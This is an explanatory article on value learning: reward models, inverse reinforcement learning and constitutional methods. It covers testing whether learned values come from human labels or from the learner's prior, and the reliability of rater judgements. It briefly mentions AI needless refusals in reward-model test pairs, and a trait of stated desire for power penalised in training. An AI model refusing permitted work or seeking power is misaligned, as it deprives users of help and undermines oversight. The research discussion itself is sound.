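# How to tell whether an AI's learned values come from human data or from the learner's own priors

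## What value learning takes from people and what the learner supplies

Value learning is any method that infers what an AI system should aim at from human judgements, human behaviour or written principles. Developers use it because it is very hard to write down everything people want from a capable machine as an explicit objective. The values a system learns depend both on this human input, called the value data, and on the learner's prior, which is everything that favours some values over others before any value data comes in. In current systems, the largest part of the prior is usually a language model already trained on an enormous amount of general text.

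A reward model scores possible responses so that the ones people prefer score higher. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every word and word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two of the ten came from the same developer and the same preference data, but were built on different language models, called base models. The one built on Google's Gemma 2 scored "LOVE" highest. The one built on Meta's Llama 3.2 scored "freedom" highest, with "LOVE" fourth, a tenth of a point behind three spellings of "freedom". The difference is modest, but the raters' choices cannot explain it, and Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trace it to the base models.

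### Fitting a reward model to people's choices

To build a reward model, the developer first writes guidelines for what counts as a good response (usually some mix of helpful, harmless and honest). A language model produces two responses to the same prompt, and a paid rater who has read the guidelines picks the better one. A typical dataset holds at least tens of thousands of these choices.

Turning choices into scores takes a theory of how scores produce choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, then

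P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The probability is 50% when the scores are equal and approaches 100% as A's lead grows. In the Llama-based model above, "freedom" scores 3.359 and "LOVE" scores 3.250. The formula converts this difference of 0.109 into a 52.7% chance that a person would pick "freedom".

Training runs this backwards. The developer takes the base model, adds a small layer that converts its final internal state into a single number, and adjusts the weights until the raters' actual choices come out as probable as possible. The loss on each pair is

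loss = −log P(chosen response preferred to rejected response)

If a rater picks "freedom" in the example, the loss is 0.640. If the rater picks "LOVE", the loss is 0.749, and training moves the two scores closer together until "LOVE" eventually scores higher. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score does not change it. For the same reason, the Gemma-based model's score of 4.562 for "LOVE" does not show a stronger preference for love than the Llama-based model's 3.250.

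The reward model then stands in for the raters. A reinforcement learning algorithm generates responses, scores them with the reward model and shifts a language model towards responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model whose recipe became standard, used about 10,000 example answers to teach the question-and-answer format, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final stage, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). These amounts are tiny compared with the pretraining text.

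### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Ng and Russell stated formally in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), works from what people do. A state is the situation at one moment. For a driver on a motorway, it includes the driver's lane and speed and the positions of the other cars. An action is something the driver can do in that state, such as braking or changing lane. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, so it fully describes how this person drives. A reward function assigns a number to each step from one state to the next. The discount factor, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of later rewards. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from the reward function and looks for the policy with the largest discounted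 total, while IRL starts from the policy and looks for the reward function.

That search needs an assumption about how rewards lead to behaviour, which Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the behavioural model. The simplest assumption is that people always act optimally. Since they plainly don't, many algorithms assume noisy rationality instead, also known as Boltzmann rationality:

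P(action a in state s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / [sum of exp(β Q(s, b)) over every available action b]

Here Q(s, a) is the discounted total reward the person can expect after taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The number β sets how reliable the person is. The person chooses almost at random when β is near zero and nearly always takes the best action when β is large.

Suppose the driver chooses between two lanes and takes the left one 73% of the time. The left lane must be worth one point more than the right if β is 1, but only 0.2 points more if β is 5. The driving is identical in both cases, so the difference in the inferred preference comes from the analyst's assumption about the driver's reliability.

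With two options, the formula has the same form as Bradley-Terry. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) extends this idea, arguing that demonstrations, comparisons, and even pushing a robot away or switching it off can count as approximately rational choices given some reward. Reward models and IRL therefore rest on much the same assumptions about how people choose.

Bayesian versions of IRL bring the prior into the open. As *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lays out the scheme, the analyst first assigns a probability to every candidate reward function, then works out how likely the demonstrations would be under each, and combines the two:

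P(reward | demonstrations) ∝ P(reward) × P(demonstrations | reward)

The first factor is the learner's contribution. The second depends on both the human's behaviour and the learner's assumptions, because computing it requires a behavioural model, typically noisy rationality with some chosen β.

### Turning written principles into training data

A constitutional method replaces many individual human judgements with a short text. In the original version, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), human guidance on which answers were harmful consisted of 16 principles for each of two stages, plus some worked examples.

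In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to draw out a harmful response, such as a request for help with hacking a neighbour's wifi. A script picks a principle at random and prompts the model to criticise its answer using that principle and then rewrite it. Bai and colleagues sampled four rewrites for each of 182,831 prompts, most of which were machine-written, and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the results.

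In the second stage, the fine-tuned model produces two responses to each prompt. A separate feedback model sees them as options (A) and (B) in a multiple-choice question, along with a principle for choosing between them. One principle is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". The training label is the pair of probabilities that the feedback model gives to (A) and (B), such as 80% and 20%. The team combined 182,831 of these AI labels on harmlessness with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness. They then used RLHF, fitting a reward model to the combined data and training against it.

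Anthropic, where this work took place, has since moved from a list of principles to a long document that explains its reasons. Claude models use the document to write training material: texts that teach its content, conversations where it might be relevant, answers that fit it, and rankings of possible answers. Anthropic can then train later versions of Claude on this material.

### Where the prior enters

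| Entry point | Reward model | Inverse reinforcement learning | Constitutional method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained weights | The base model under the scoring layer | None in the classical algorithms | The models that answer, revise, judge and learn |
| Assumed model of human choice | Bradley-Terry | Optimality or noisy rationality, with a discount factor | Bradley-Terry again, fitted partly to AI labels |
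| Set of candidate rewards | Whatever the network can represent | Often weighted sums of listed features | Whatever the network can represent |
| Regularisation | Short training; a penalty for leaving the starting model | Terms that exclude empty explanations | The same penalty; limits on how confident labels may be |
| Interpreter of the principles | Human raters, reading guidelines | None | The feedback model |

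Pretraining can give a reward model preferences that no rater expressed. Christian and colleagues (2025) found that more common English words tended to get higher scores, in all ten models when the question was about the "best" thing and in seven when it was about the "worst". Positive words are more common, which could explain part of this, but with sentiment held constant the effect remained statistically significant in two to eight of the ten models, depending on the question. The researchers suspect that the effect comes from the base model, which was originally trained to predict likely words.

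The assumed model of choice is least accurate when two rewards are far apart. The Llama-based reward model gave its lowest score, −11.43, to a fragment of computer code. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the chance that a person would prefer this fragment to "freedom" is below one in two million, but tired raters click the wrong button far more often than that. To account for such errors, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which brought learning from comparisons to deep neural networks, added an error rate that stays constant however large the gap in reward. IRL also usually assumes that people are neutral towards risk and discount the future at a steady exponential rate, but Skalse and Abate point to a large behavioural literature in which people often depart from both assumptions.

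A learner cannot learn values that its set of candidate rewards excludes. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which uses driving as an example, assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features. If those features are speed, lane and distance to the next car, the learner cannot learn a separate weight for passenger comfort, however many demonstrations it sees.

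Regularisation, meaning any extra term or rule that steers training towards some solutions, selects among the solutions that the data doesn't rule out. It is especially important in IRL, because a reward that is the same everywhere makes every policy optimal and so is consistent with any behaviour. Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, exclude such solutions by adding a term that depends on the policy. Other methods in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) use rules of thumb or domain knowledge. All these methods give the learner an inductive bias, a tendency to choose one solution among several that fit equally well.

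In RLHF the usual regulariser is a penalty on the distance between the trained language model and its starting point. If λ is the weight of the penalty, the ideal result has a simple form:

new probability of a response ∝ old probability × exp(reward / λ)

If the starting model makes response A four times as likely as response B and λ = 1, B needs a reward 1.39 points higher than A's to become equally likely after training. A pretrained model can therefore influence an assistant in two ways, through the reward model's scores and through the starting probabilities in this formula.

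Constitutional training also uses a regulariser. When Bai and colleagues had the feedback model reason step by step before answering, its labels were close to 0% or 100%, and models trained on them gave more extreme responses. The team restricted the labels to between 40% and 60%, a range that no principle in the constitution specifies.

The shorter a constitution is, the more its effect depends on how the model interprets it. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tried a constitution that amounted to "do what's best for humanity". Using it with their largest model (175 billion parameters) produced an assistant almost as harmless as one trained on detailed principles. But they call it a potentially huge problem that the AI decides what the phrase means. They expect its interpretation to be culture-bound and to depend, in some complex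 way, on the pretraining text.

### Why the source of a value matters

A developer who dislikes something in a model needs to know whether new labels will fix it. Bai and colleagues found that an earlier assistant kept evading controversial questions, which they attributed to raters who had rewarded evasive answers. If they were right, the remedy is to instruct the raters differently and collect new choices. It is less clear what would fix a more serious problem in the Gemma-based and Llama-based models, which both ranked words for minority groups (Black people in one and gay people in the other) near the bottom of their lists, even as answers to a cheerful question. Christian and colleagues think it likely that such words appear disproportionately in the responses that raters reject. If so, rebalancing the preference data should help. But they did not retrain any models on different data,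 and the base models could have learned the same association from general text. In that case, a developer could pay for new labels and see little change.

Whether an AI's values come from people or from its own priors also determines whether consulting the public has any effect. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three reasons for asking people. Their judgements may extend the designers' own, provide evidence about some question, or carry authority because the people concerned have a right to decide. A strong prior is acceptable in the first two cases if the result is accurate, but not in the third. If the public drafts a constitution and the feedback model would have produced the same labels from almost any other text, the public has decided nothing, even if people like the resulting assistant. The paper describes Collective Constitutional AI, a variant that draws principles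 from members of the public, as a mix of authority and evidence, so this problem applies to such projects.

The learner also supplies values for whatever the value data didn't cover. The Gemma-based reward model gives "felicity" 4.469 and "sonder" 4.219, the latter a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. Raters are very unlikely to have compared the two. The network extrapolated the ordering from their choices about other things, using a sense of both words that came from pretraining. Value learning needs such extrapolation because nobody could label every case, and it can work well. Kundu and colleagues trained a reward model against five traits, including a stated desire for power, and it also penalised narcissism and psychopathy, which were not among the five. They also warn that a model trained on one general principle may look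 robustly harmless and still fail in unexpected ways.

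## What it means for a learned value to depend on human data

A tester can find out how much a learned value depends on human data by changing only the data and seeing how much the value changes. A learned value here is any number that describes what the trained system favours, such as the gap between two rewards or the share of requests an assistant refuses. The learner is everything that goes into training apart from the value data: the base model, the assumed model of human choice, the regularisation, and settings such as the length of training.

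If V(D, L) is the value that learner L acquires from data D, then

data dependence = V(D′, L) − V(D, L)

learner dependence = V(D, L′) − V(D, L)

where D′ is a changed dataset and L′ a changed learner. Dividing the data dependence by the size of the change in the data gives a slope, which makes different tests easier to compare. Prior dominance is the case in which V(D, L) stays nearly the same whatever the data says.

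These definitions borrow from philosophical theories that treat causes as "handles or devices for manipulating effects" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causation and Manipulability*). This approach suits value learning well because a developer can swap the labels or the base model and train again, although philosophers have raised many difficulties for it as a general theory of causation.

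A learned value can depend on both human data and the learner's priors. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared reward models built on three families of language model and found that each favoured text from its own family slightly more than the other reward models did. Reward models trained on a preference dataset that included answers from Tulu, one of the three families, also favoured Tulu's answers more than reward models trained on a different dataset did. The base model still had an effect when reward models trained on the same dataset were compared.

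### Agreement with people is a different thing

Even without value data, a prior can make a system's judgements agree closely with people's, which is what developers often check. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, had four purely pretrained models label 2,024 moral claims as true or false, including "It's polite to quit a job with no notice". The claims came from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgements, but the models saw none of the human labels. For each model, an algorithm searched for a set of labels that contained no contradictions and in which the model could easily predict each label from the others.

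These labels matched the human ones at least 81% of the time for all four models. Three of the four models did slightly better after fine-tuning on these labels than after fine-tuning on human labels. Yet the labels did not depend on the human data at all, because the algorithm would have produced the same ones if the crowdworkers had given the opposite answers.

The philosopher Robert Nozick similarly distinguished knowledge from lucky true belief. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that someone who believes a truth by accident would still believe it in some similar situation where it was false. A person who glances at a stopped clock at the right moment gets the time right, but would have read the same time ten minutes later. Likewise, a value that comes entirely from the prior may match people's answers today but would stay the same if their answers changed.

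### A worked example

Suppose a developer surveys people to find out what share would like an assistant to point out a flaw in their plans without being asked. Before the survey, the learner's best guess is 75%. A beta distribution, which spreads probability over the numbers between 0 and 1, can represent both this guess and how confident the learner is in it. Beta(a, b) has a mean of a/(a + b), and *A Bayesian Treatment Selection Design for Phase II Randomised Cancer Clinical Trials* describes such a prior as information from a + b "pseudo observations". A Beta(30, 10) prior therefore has a mean of 75% and acts like 40 earlier answers, 30 of them yes.

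When x out of n people say yes, the updating rule simply adds the new answers to the old. *Bayesian Sequential Monitoring of Single-Arm Trials* uses the same rule to track how many patients respond to a treatment:

posterior = Beta(a + x, b + n − x)

The developer asks 40 people. If 30 say yes, the posterior is Beta(60, 20), with a mean of 0.75, the same as with no data. If 10 say yes, the posterior is Beta(40, 40), with a mean of 0.50. Between these two outcomes, the share of yes answers differs by 0.50 and the estimate differs by 0.25, so the slope is 0.5.

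The general formula shows where this number comes from:

posterior mean = [n/(n + a + b)] × (share of yes answers) + [(a + b)/(n + a + b)] × (prior mean)

The slope is the first weight, n/(n + a + b), which here is 40/80. The second weight is the learner dependence. If the developer keeps the 30 yes answers out of 40 but starts from Beta(10, 30), with a mean of 0.25, the estimate falls from 0.75 to 0.50, again half the change in the prior mean. The two weights add up to 1 because the estimate is a weighted average. This isn't guaranteed for neural networks, where the effect of new labels may depend on the base model. If it does, splitting the variation between data and learner takes a more elaborate experiment.

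Three learners with the same prior mean but different degrees of firmness show why agreement is a poor guide:

| Prior | Estimate if 30 of 40 say yes | Estimate if 10 of 40 say yes | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(3, 1) | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| Beta(30, 10) | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Beta(300, 100) | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.09 |

A developer who saw only the first survey could not tell the three apart, because all of them would appear perfectly accurate. The third is close to prior dominance, since its estimate would fall only to 0.68 even if all 40 people said no.

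### Power-scaling the prior and the data

In this example it is easy to redo the calculation with different answers. For more complicated Bayesian models, *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues, 2023) describes a check that takes less computation. A posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under each candidate value. Power-scaling raises one of the two to a power α close to 1, leaves the other unchanged, and measures how the posterior changes. A power above 1 strengthens the scaled component, and a power below 1 weakens it.

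Raising the likelihood to the power α works roughly like collecting more or fewer observations. At α = 2, each of the 40 people counts twice. Raising a beta prior to the power α gives another beta distribution, Beta(αa − α + 1, αb − α + 1), so squaring Beta(30, 10) gives Beta(59, 19).

The method reuses samples from the original posterior, so the analyst doesn't have to refit the model. It weights each sample by its prior density (or its likelihood) raised to the power α − 1. It then measures the distance between the original and reweighted distributions on a scale from 0 to 1 and expresses the result as a rate per doubling of α. Kallioinen and colleagues treat a rate of 0.05 or more as a sign of sensitivity. For a standard normal distribution, that corresponds to a shift in the mean of about 0.3 standard deviations.

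If the data is informative and the prior is vague, the posterior responds to the likelihood and hardly at all to the prior. *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures* (2015) defines prior-data conflict as data supporting values to which the prior assigns little or no probability. In that case the posterior responds to both, and strengthening the prior moves its mean in the opposite direction from strengthening the likelihood. If the data is uninformative, the posterior responds much more to the prior than to the likelihood.

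The next table shows this applied to the survey with the Beta(30, 10) prior, with standard deviations in brackets. Squaring is a larger step than the method normally takes, but it makes the effects easier to see.

| Answers | Original posterior mean | Prior squared | Likelihood squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 40 yes | 0.50 (0.056) | 0.58 (0.045) | 0.42 (0.045) |
| 30 of 40 yes | 0.75 (0.048) | 0.75 (0.039) | 0.75 (0.039) |
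| 3 of 4 yes | 0.75 (0.065) | 0.76 (0.047) | 0.75 (0.062) |

The first row shows a sign of conflict between the prior and the data, because squaring the prior and squaring the likelihood move the mean in opposite directions. In the last row, squaring the prior narrows the posterior by 27%, while squaring the likelihood narrows it by only 4%, because four answers carry little information compared with a prior equivalent to 40 answers.

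In the middle row, the mean stays at 0.75 under both changes, so a tester who watched only the mean might conclude that the data has no influence, although the slope is 0.5. Power-scaling changes how much the existing answers count, not their content. To detect dependence when the prior and the people agree, a tester has to supply different answers, for instance by reversing the labels.

Kallioinen and colleagues also tested the method on real data, including a model that predicted body fat from 13 simpler measurements. They gave every coefficient the same prior, centred on zero. The coefficient for wrist size was sensitive to both the prior (0.12) and the likelihood (0.09), which pulled it in opposite directions. Wrist size varies far less than waist size, so its plausible effect per centimetre is larger, and a prior that looked harmless was holding the estimate too close to zero. After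 they rescaled the priors, the estimate moved from −1.45 to −1.86 and the sensitivity to the prior disappeared.

Another case used six measurements to tell 100 genuine banknotes from 100 counterfeits. All six coefficients were sensitive to the prior, and four showed little sensitivity to the likelihood. The measurements separated the two groups perfectly, so larger coefficients would always fit the data better, and only the prior kept them finite. The same happens in a reward model when every rater prefers response A to response B. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows, so the size of the gap depends on the learner, even though the raters determine which response scores higher.

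Sensitivity to the prior is not a fault in itself. Kallioinen and colleagues caution against adjusting a prior until the sensitivity warnings stop, because the analyst may have had good reasons for choosing it.

### Why large networks need retraining experiments

Power-scaling requires both a prior that the analyst can write down and many draws from the posterior. A reward model with billions of parameters normally comes with neither. Its prior is spread across the starting weights, the training algorithm and the decision about when to stop training, and training produces only one set of weights.

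An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, used this method to look for bad labels in preference data. In one test, they altered 6.56% of the labels in a set of 15,000 comparisons to favour longer responses. Influence scores identified the altered labels better than GPT-4o or standard outlier detection did. The researchers also used the scores to flag 100 comparisons in the original data, and human annotators judged 47 of them mislabelled.

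Finding suspicious labels is easier than measuring how much a value depends on the labels as a whole. The standard influence formula assumes that the loss is shaped like a single smooth bowl, which is false of neural networks. It also estimates the effect of a tiny change to one example. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, points out that influence scores may miss redundancy, where only removing a whole group of examples has a measurable effect. Preference data is likely to be highly redundant. If 5,000 comparisons all favour politeness, deleting any one will change almost nothing.

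Comparisons of influence functions with actual retraining have given mixed results. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that they performed poorly in most settings. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, then checked whether those sentences had high influence scores. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained it, but for facts the figure was at most 35%. Many of the other high-scoring sentences were indirectly relevant, so the scores were far from random, but they are still too unreliable to replace retraining.

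Wang, Donoway and Murfet's *Patterning in Practice* (2026) comes closest to power-scaling for a large reward model. They wanted to stop a reward model with 9 billion parameters from favouring long and heavily formatted responses. They estimated how giving more weight to each of 74,508 comparisons would change the model's expected errors on a benchmark. The calculation uses the result, also used in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025), that an example's influence on a quantity is the negative covariance between that quantity and the loss on the example, across many sets of model weights drawn from the posterior.

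Wang and colleagues sampled these weights only near the trained model, using an artificial bell-shaped prior centred on it. Their estimates therefore concern small changes around one solution and do not measure the influence of the original base model. The estimates took about 2,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's B200 chips. The changes the researchers wanted reversed the labels on 5.3% of the comparisons, which was too many for the approximation to guarantee the outcome, so they also had to retrain the model to see the result.

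After retraining, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on test pairs where the better response was the shorter or plainer one. The base model and the underlying comparisons were the same, so this change directly measures data dependence. But accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2% on pairs where the better response was a full answer and the worse one was a needless refusal in a plainer style. The researchers traced most of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal and the preferred one was a full answer more than twice as long. Restoring the normal weight of those pairs recovered about two-thirds of the loss.

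Retraining is practical because it only has to cover the value-learning stage. Min and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter reward models on a single graphics card. A tester can therefore run the counterfactual directly, and repeat it with different random seeds to see how much the result varies by chance.

### Hard cases for the definition

Prior dominance is easiest to misjudge when the prior is correct. If 75% of a population say yes to a survey question, a learner that always answers 75%, whatever the survey finds, is perfectly accurate. By the definition it still shows prior dominance, because its answer doesn't depend on the data at all. The term describes where the value came from and doesn't imply an error. A developer who wanted an accurate estimate has nothing to fix until opinion shifts, but one who promised to let people decide has already broken that promise.

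Even a reasonable learner may change little if it has too little data. With the Beta(30, 10) prior and only four people, the slope is 4/44, or 0.09. The stronger Beta(300, 100) prior gives the same slope with 40 people, so a single test cannot show whether a low slope comes from too little data or too strong a prior. Repeating the test with more people can distinguish the two. With 400 answers, the slope rises to 0.91 for the first prior but only 0.50 for the second.

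If a prior gives a value zero probability, no amount of data can make the learner adopt it. Power-scaling will not reveal the problem, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. The driving learner in the previous section, whose features left out passenger comfort, had this defect.

A change in the data may affect the strength of a preference without changing the ranking. If the number of yes answers drops from 30 to 20 out of 40, the estimate falls from 0.75 to 0.625 and the corresponding gap in Bradley-Terry rewards falls from 1.10 to 0.51. Yes still wins, as it would with any number of yes answers above 10. An assistant that always gives the higher-scoring response would behave identically after the change. An assistant trained by RLHF might not, because the penalty for moving away from the starting model makes the size of the gap matter. If the two responses began equally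 likely and the penalty weight λ is 1, it would give the favoured response 62.5% of the time instead of 75%. Both the slope and the point at which the ranking flips are therefore worth reporting, because a test that counts only flips would score this change as zero.

### The objection that pretraining text is human data too

People wrote nearly all the text that base models learn from. On this view, the learner's prior is itself a summary of what a vast number of people have written, so contrasting it with human data is misleading. The prior might even represent humanity better than a few dozen paid raters do. Alizadeh and colleagues' result fits this view well. Their models agreed with crowdworkers without being given the labels, presumably because pretraining text is full of moral judgements. The Norm Bank also draws on existing public datasets, some of which may have been in the models'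 training data.

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers a theory in which pretraining text and value data differ only in quantity, which makes the prior look even more like ordinary data. The theory treats pretraining and later alignment training as one model compressing two datasets. It predicts that if developers then fine-tune the model on a little unrelated material, the model's fit to each dataset worsens in inverse proportion to the dataset's size, so the fit to the small alignment dataset worsens most.

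The objection is correct that people wrote the text, but nobody asked them how an AI system should behave, and they have no way to change the result by giving an answer. Much of the text is advertising, fiction or argument for its own sake, and some of the writers have since changed their minds or died. By contrast, a rater who changes her mind can relabel a comparison, and the developer can retrain on the new label in days.

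Developers also decide which text to include and how to train on it. Christian and colleagues (2026) found that reward models built on Llama leaned towards words about agency (the psychological dimension of power and achievement), while those built on Gemma leaned towards words about communion (warmth and connection). This held even when the preference data and fine-tuning were identical. Both leanings may well come from human writing, but a developer who picks one base model over the other chooses between them for everyone.

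The objection is therefore a good reason to take a strong prior seriously as evidence of what most people value, but relying on that prior does not give the people consulted a say.

The boundary between human data and the learner's priors also needs care when the base model has already had some alignment training. Wang and colleagues started from a version of Gemma that Google had tuned to follow instructions, so their learner had already gone through a round of value learning. A test on such a model measures dependence on the new raters only, and any influence from the earlier raters counts as part of the prior.

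## Checking that the human answers are stable enough to learn from

A learner can follow its value data closely and still learn nothing about what people value. Suppose raters tend to pick whichever response appears on the left, and the developer happens to put the longer response there. The reward model will learn to favour length. Retraining it on reversed labels would reverse this preference, so the test would show high data dependence, even though no rater had a view about length. A tester should therefore check the answers before measuring anything about the learner.

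### Raters who missed a swap

Choice blindness is people's failure to notice that someone has switched the option they chose. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested for it in the kind of task that produces preference data. Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of AI responses from a public Anthropic dataset. For ten of the pairs, a page then displayed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for reasons. In four of those ten cases, the page showed the response the person had rejected. It didn't label the response A or B, and it didn't show the other response.

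Raters objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. Of the 50 raters, 39 missed all four of their swaps. One rater had chosen an answer explaining that Lucifer's title "morning star" comes from the planet Venus. When shown the rejected answer, which calls Lucifer a planet, the rater praised it as "specific and accurate".

Wu used language models, with manual checks, to trace each written reason to one of the two responses:

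| What the written reason contained | Swaps |
|---|---|
| An objection that this was the wrong response | 18 (9.0%) |
| Content from the response the rater had really chosen | 69 (34.5%) |
| Content from the swapped response | 42 (21.0%) |
| Praise too vague to trace | 71 (35.5%) |

So in about a fifth of the swaps, people clearly defended a choice they had never made. In another third, their reasons still fitted their original choice, which suggests that the judgement had left some trace.

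Missing a swap doesn't prove that there was no preference. Someone can prefer one of two unfamiliar paragraphs and still fail to recognise it a few seconds later. Some people also notice the swap but don't mention it at the time. Nine of Wu's participants never objected during the task but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of such covert detection from swap experiments that measured people's pupils.

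Wu replies that silent detection makes no difference to a developer, who sees only the labels. But in ordinary annotation nobody swaps the rater's choice, and the platform records the label when the rater clicks. The experiment is therefore better evidence of unreliable explanations than of unreliable labels. The swap may also change what people like, since Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that people can come to favour the swapped-in option within seconds.

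Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The dataset's own researchers had agreed with its annotators 63% of the time. Both figures compare answers from different people, so the low agreement could come from random answers, consistent disagreement or a mixture. The problem wouldn't show up in the reward model's accuracy either, because that barely changed when Wu deliberately corrupted a modest share of the labels.

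### Answers that are not preferences

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should find out whether answers are preferences at all before working out how to combine them. They distinguish four kinds of answer, and their examples come mostly from PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot replies:

- A non-attitude comes from someone who has no view but has to answer. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
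- A constructed preference takes shape on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind. A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model got 87 and 54 from the same person, who may have found it balanced the first time and evasive the second.
- A measurement artifact is a slip or a misreading. A reply that merely repeated the user's prompt got 47 and then 1.
- A genuine preference survives repetition and rewording, although it may not be fully settled.

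People in PRISM scored 683 pairs of nearly identical items, and in 136 pairs (20%) the same person's two scores differed by at least 15 points. In 44 of those 136 pairs, the prompt, reply and model were exactly the same. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as genuine. This breakdown covers only answers selected for being inconsistent, and it depends on the researchers' judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a view on the content.

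Their second dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful various prompts are. On three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

Such inconsistency does not average out as random error would. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half did. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The paper's abstract gives the 13 points as the effect of this filtering, but the analysis describes a gap between the two halves. Dropping the less consistent half entirely would raise the overall average by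 only about half as much.

Consistent annotators aren't necessarily right. A person who rates everything 100 is perfectly consistent, and filtering out inconsistent people here also removes a more permissive opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces better reward models. A cautious tester would report results with and without the inconsistent annotators.

Consistency checks also miss differences in how raters interpret a question. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting. Both could repeat their own answers perfectly, and the tester would discover the difference only by asking them what they thought the word meant.

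### Training people to fit the algorithm

Developers sometimes shape the answers on purpose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people a game in which a delivery vehicle moves around a grid. Each move subtracts a point, a coin adds one and reaching the destination adds 50. Participants then compared pairs of short routes.

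Most of the experiments assumed one of two models of human choice. In the partial return model, people prefer the route that collects more points, while in the regret model they prefer the route whose decisions fall least short of the best available ones. For example, winning a lottery has a higher partial return than losing it, but buying the ticket was a bad decision in both cases.

The researchers tried to bring people's answers into line with one model or the other in three ways:

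| Intervention | People per group | Did answers move towards the intended model? |
|---|---|---|
| Display each route's partial return or regret | 39 to 43 | Yes, for both models |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Yes, for both models |
| Change only the question | 9 | Slightly for partial return; no significant change for regret |

In the last experiment, the neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" and the partial return version was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" When the team taught people in one game and tested them in another, the lesson carried over for partial return but not for regret, possibly because regret is tiring to calculate. Reward functions learned from the adjusted answers led to near-optimal driving more often, except when the team taught people partial return within the original game, which made the results worse.

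Everyone in these experiments had learned the same points system, so differences between the groups' answers cannot come from different values. They come from the learner's assumption, which the researchers instilled in people before the algorithm learned from their answers. In the notation of the previous section, the data D depends partly on the learner L. A tester who later swaps the labels will wrongly attribute the effect of that assumption to the people rather than to the algorithm's designer.

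Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see such instructions as helping people express unchanged values in a form the algorithm can use. That is reasonable in a game where the researchers know the true reward function. Nobody knows the true reward function for real values, so it is hard to tell whether the instructions clarified raters' views or changed them. A tester can at least keep a record of the exact instructions and give some raters a neutral version.

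Raters' beliefs about the system can also affect their answers. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) showed one group a video of a self-driving car behaving well and another a video of it crashing. Both groups then chose between faster and more cautious driving, and the group that saw the crash favoured caution more. The effect was small, each group had 46 people, and neither differed significantly from people who had seen no video.

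### Repeating, reordering and rewording

The basic check is to ask the same person the same question again days later, without showing the earlier answer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did this with ten people who compared chatbot responses written with and without access to their personal information. After three days, they favoured the same response as before in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%).

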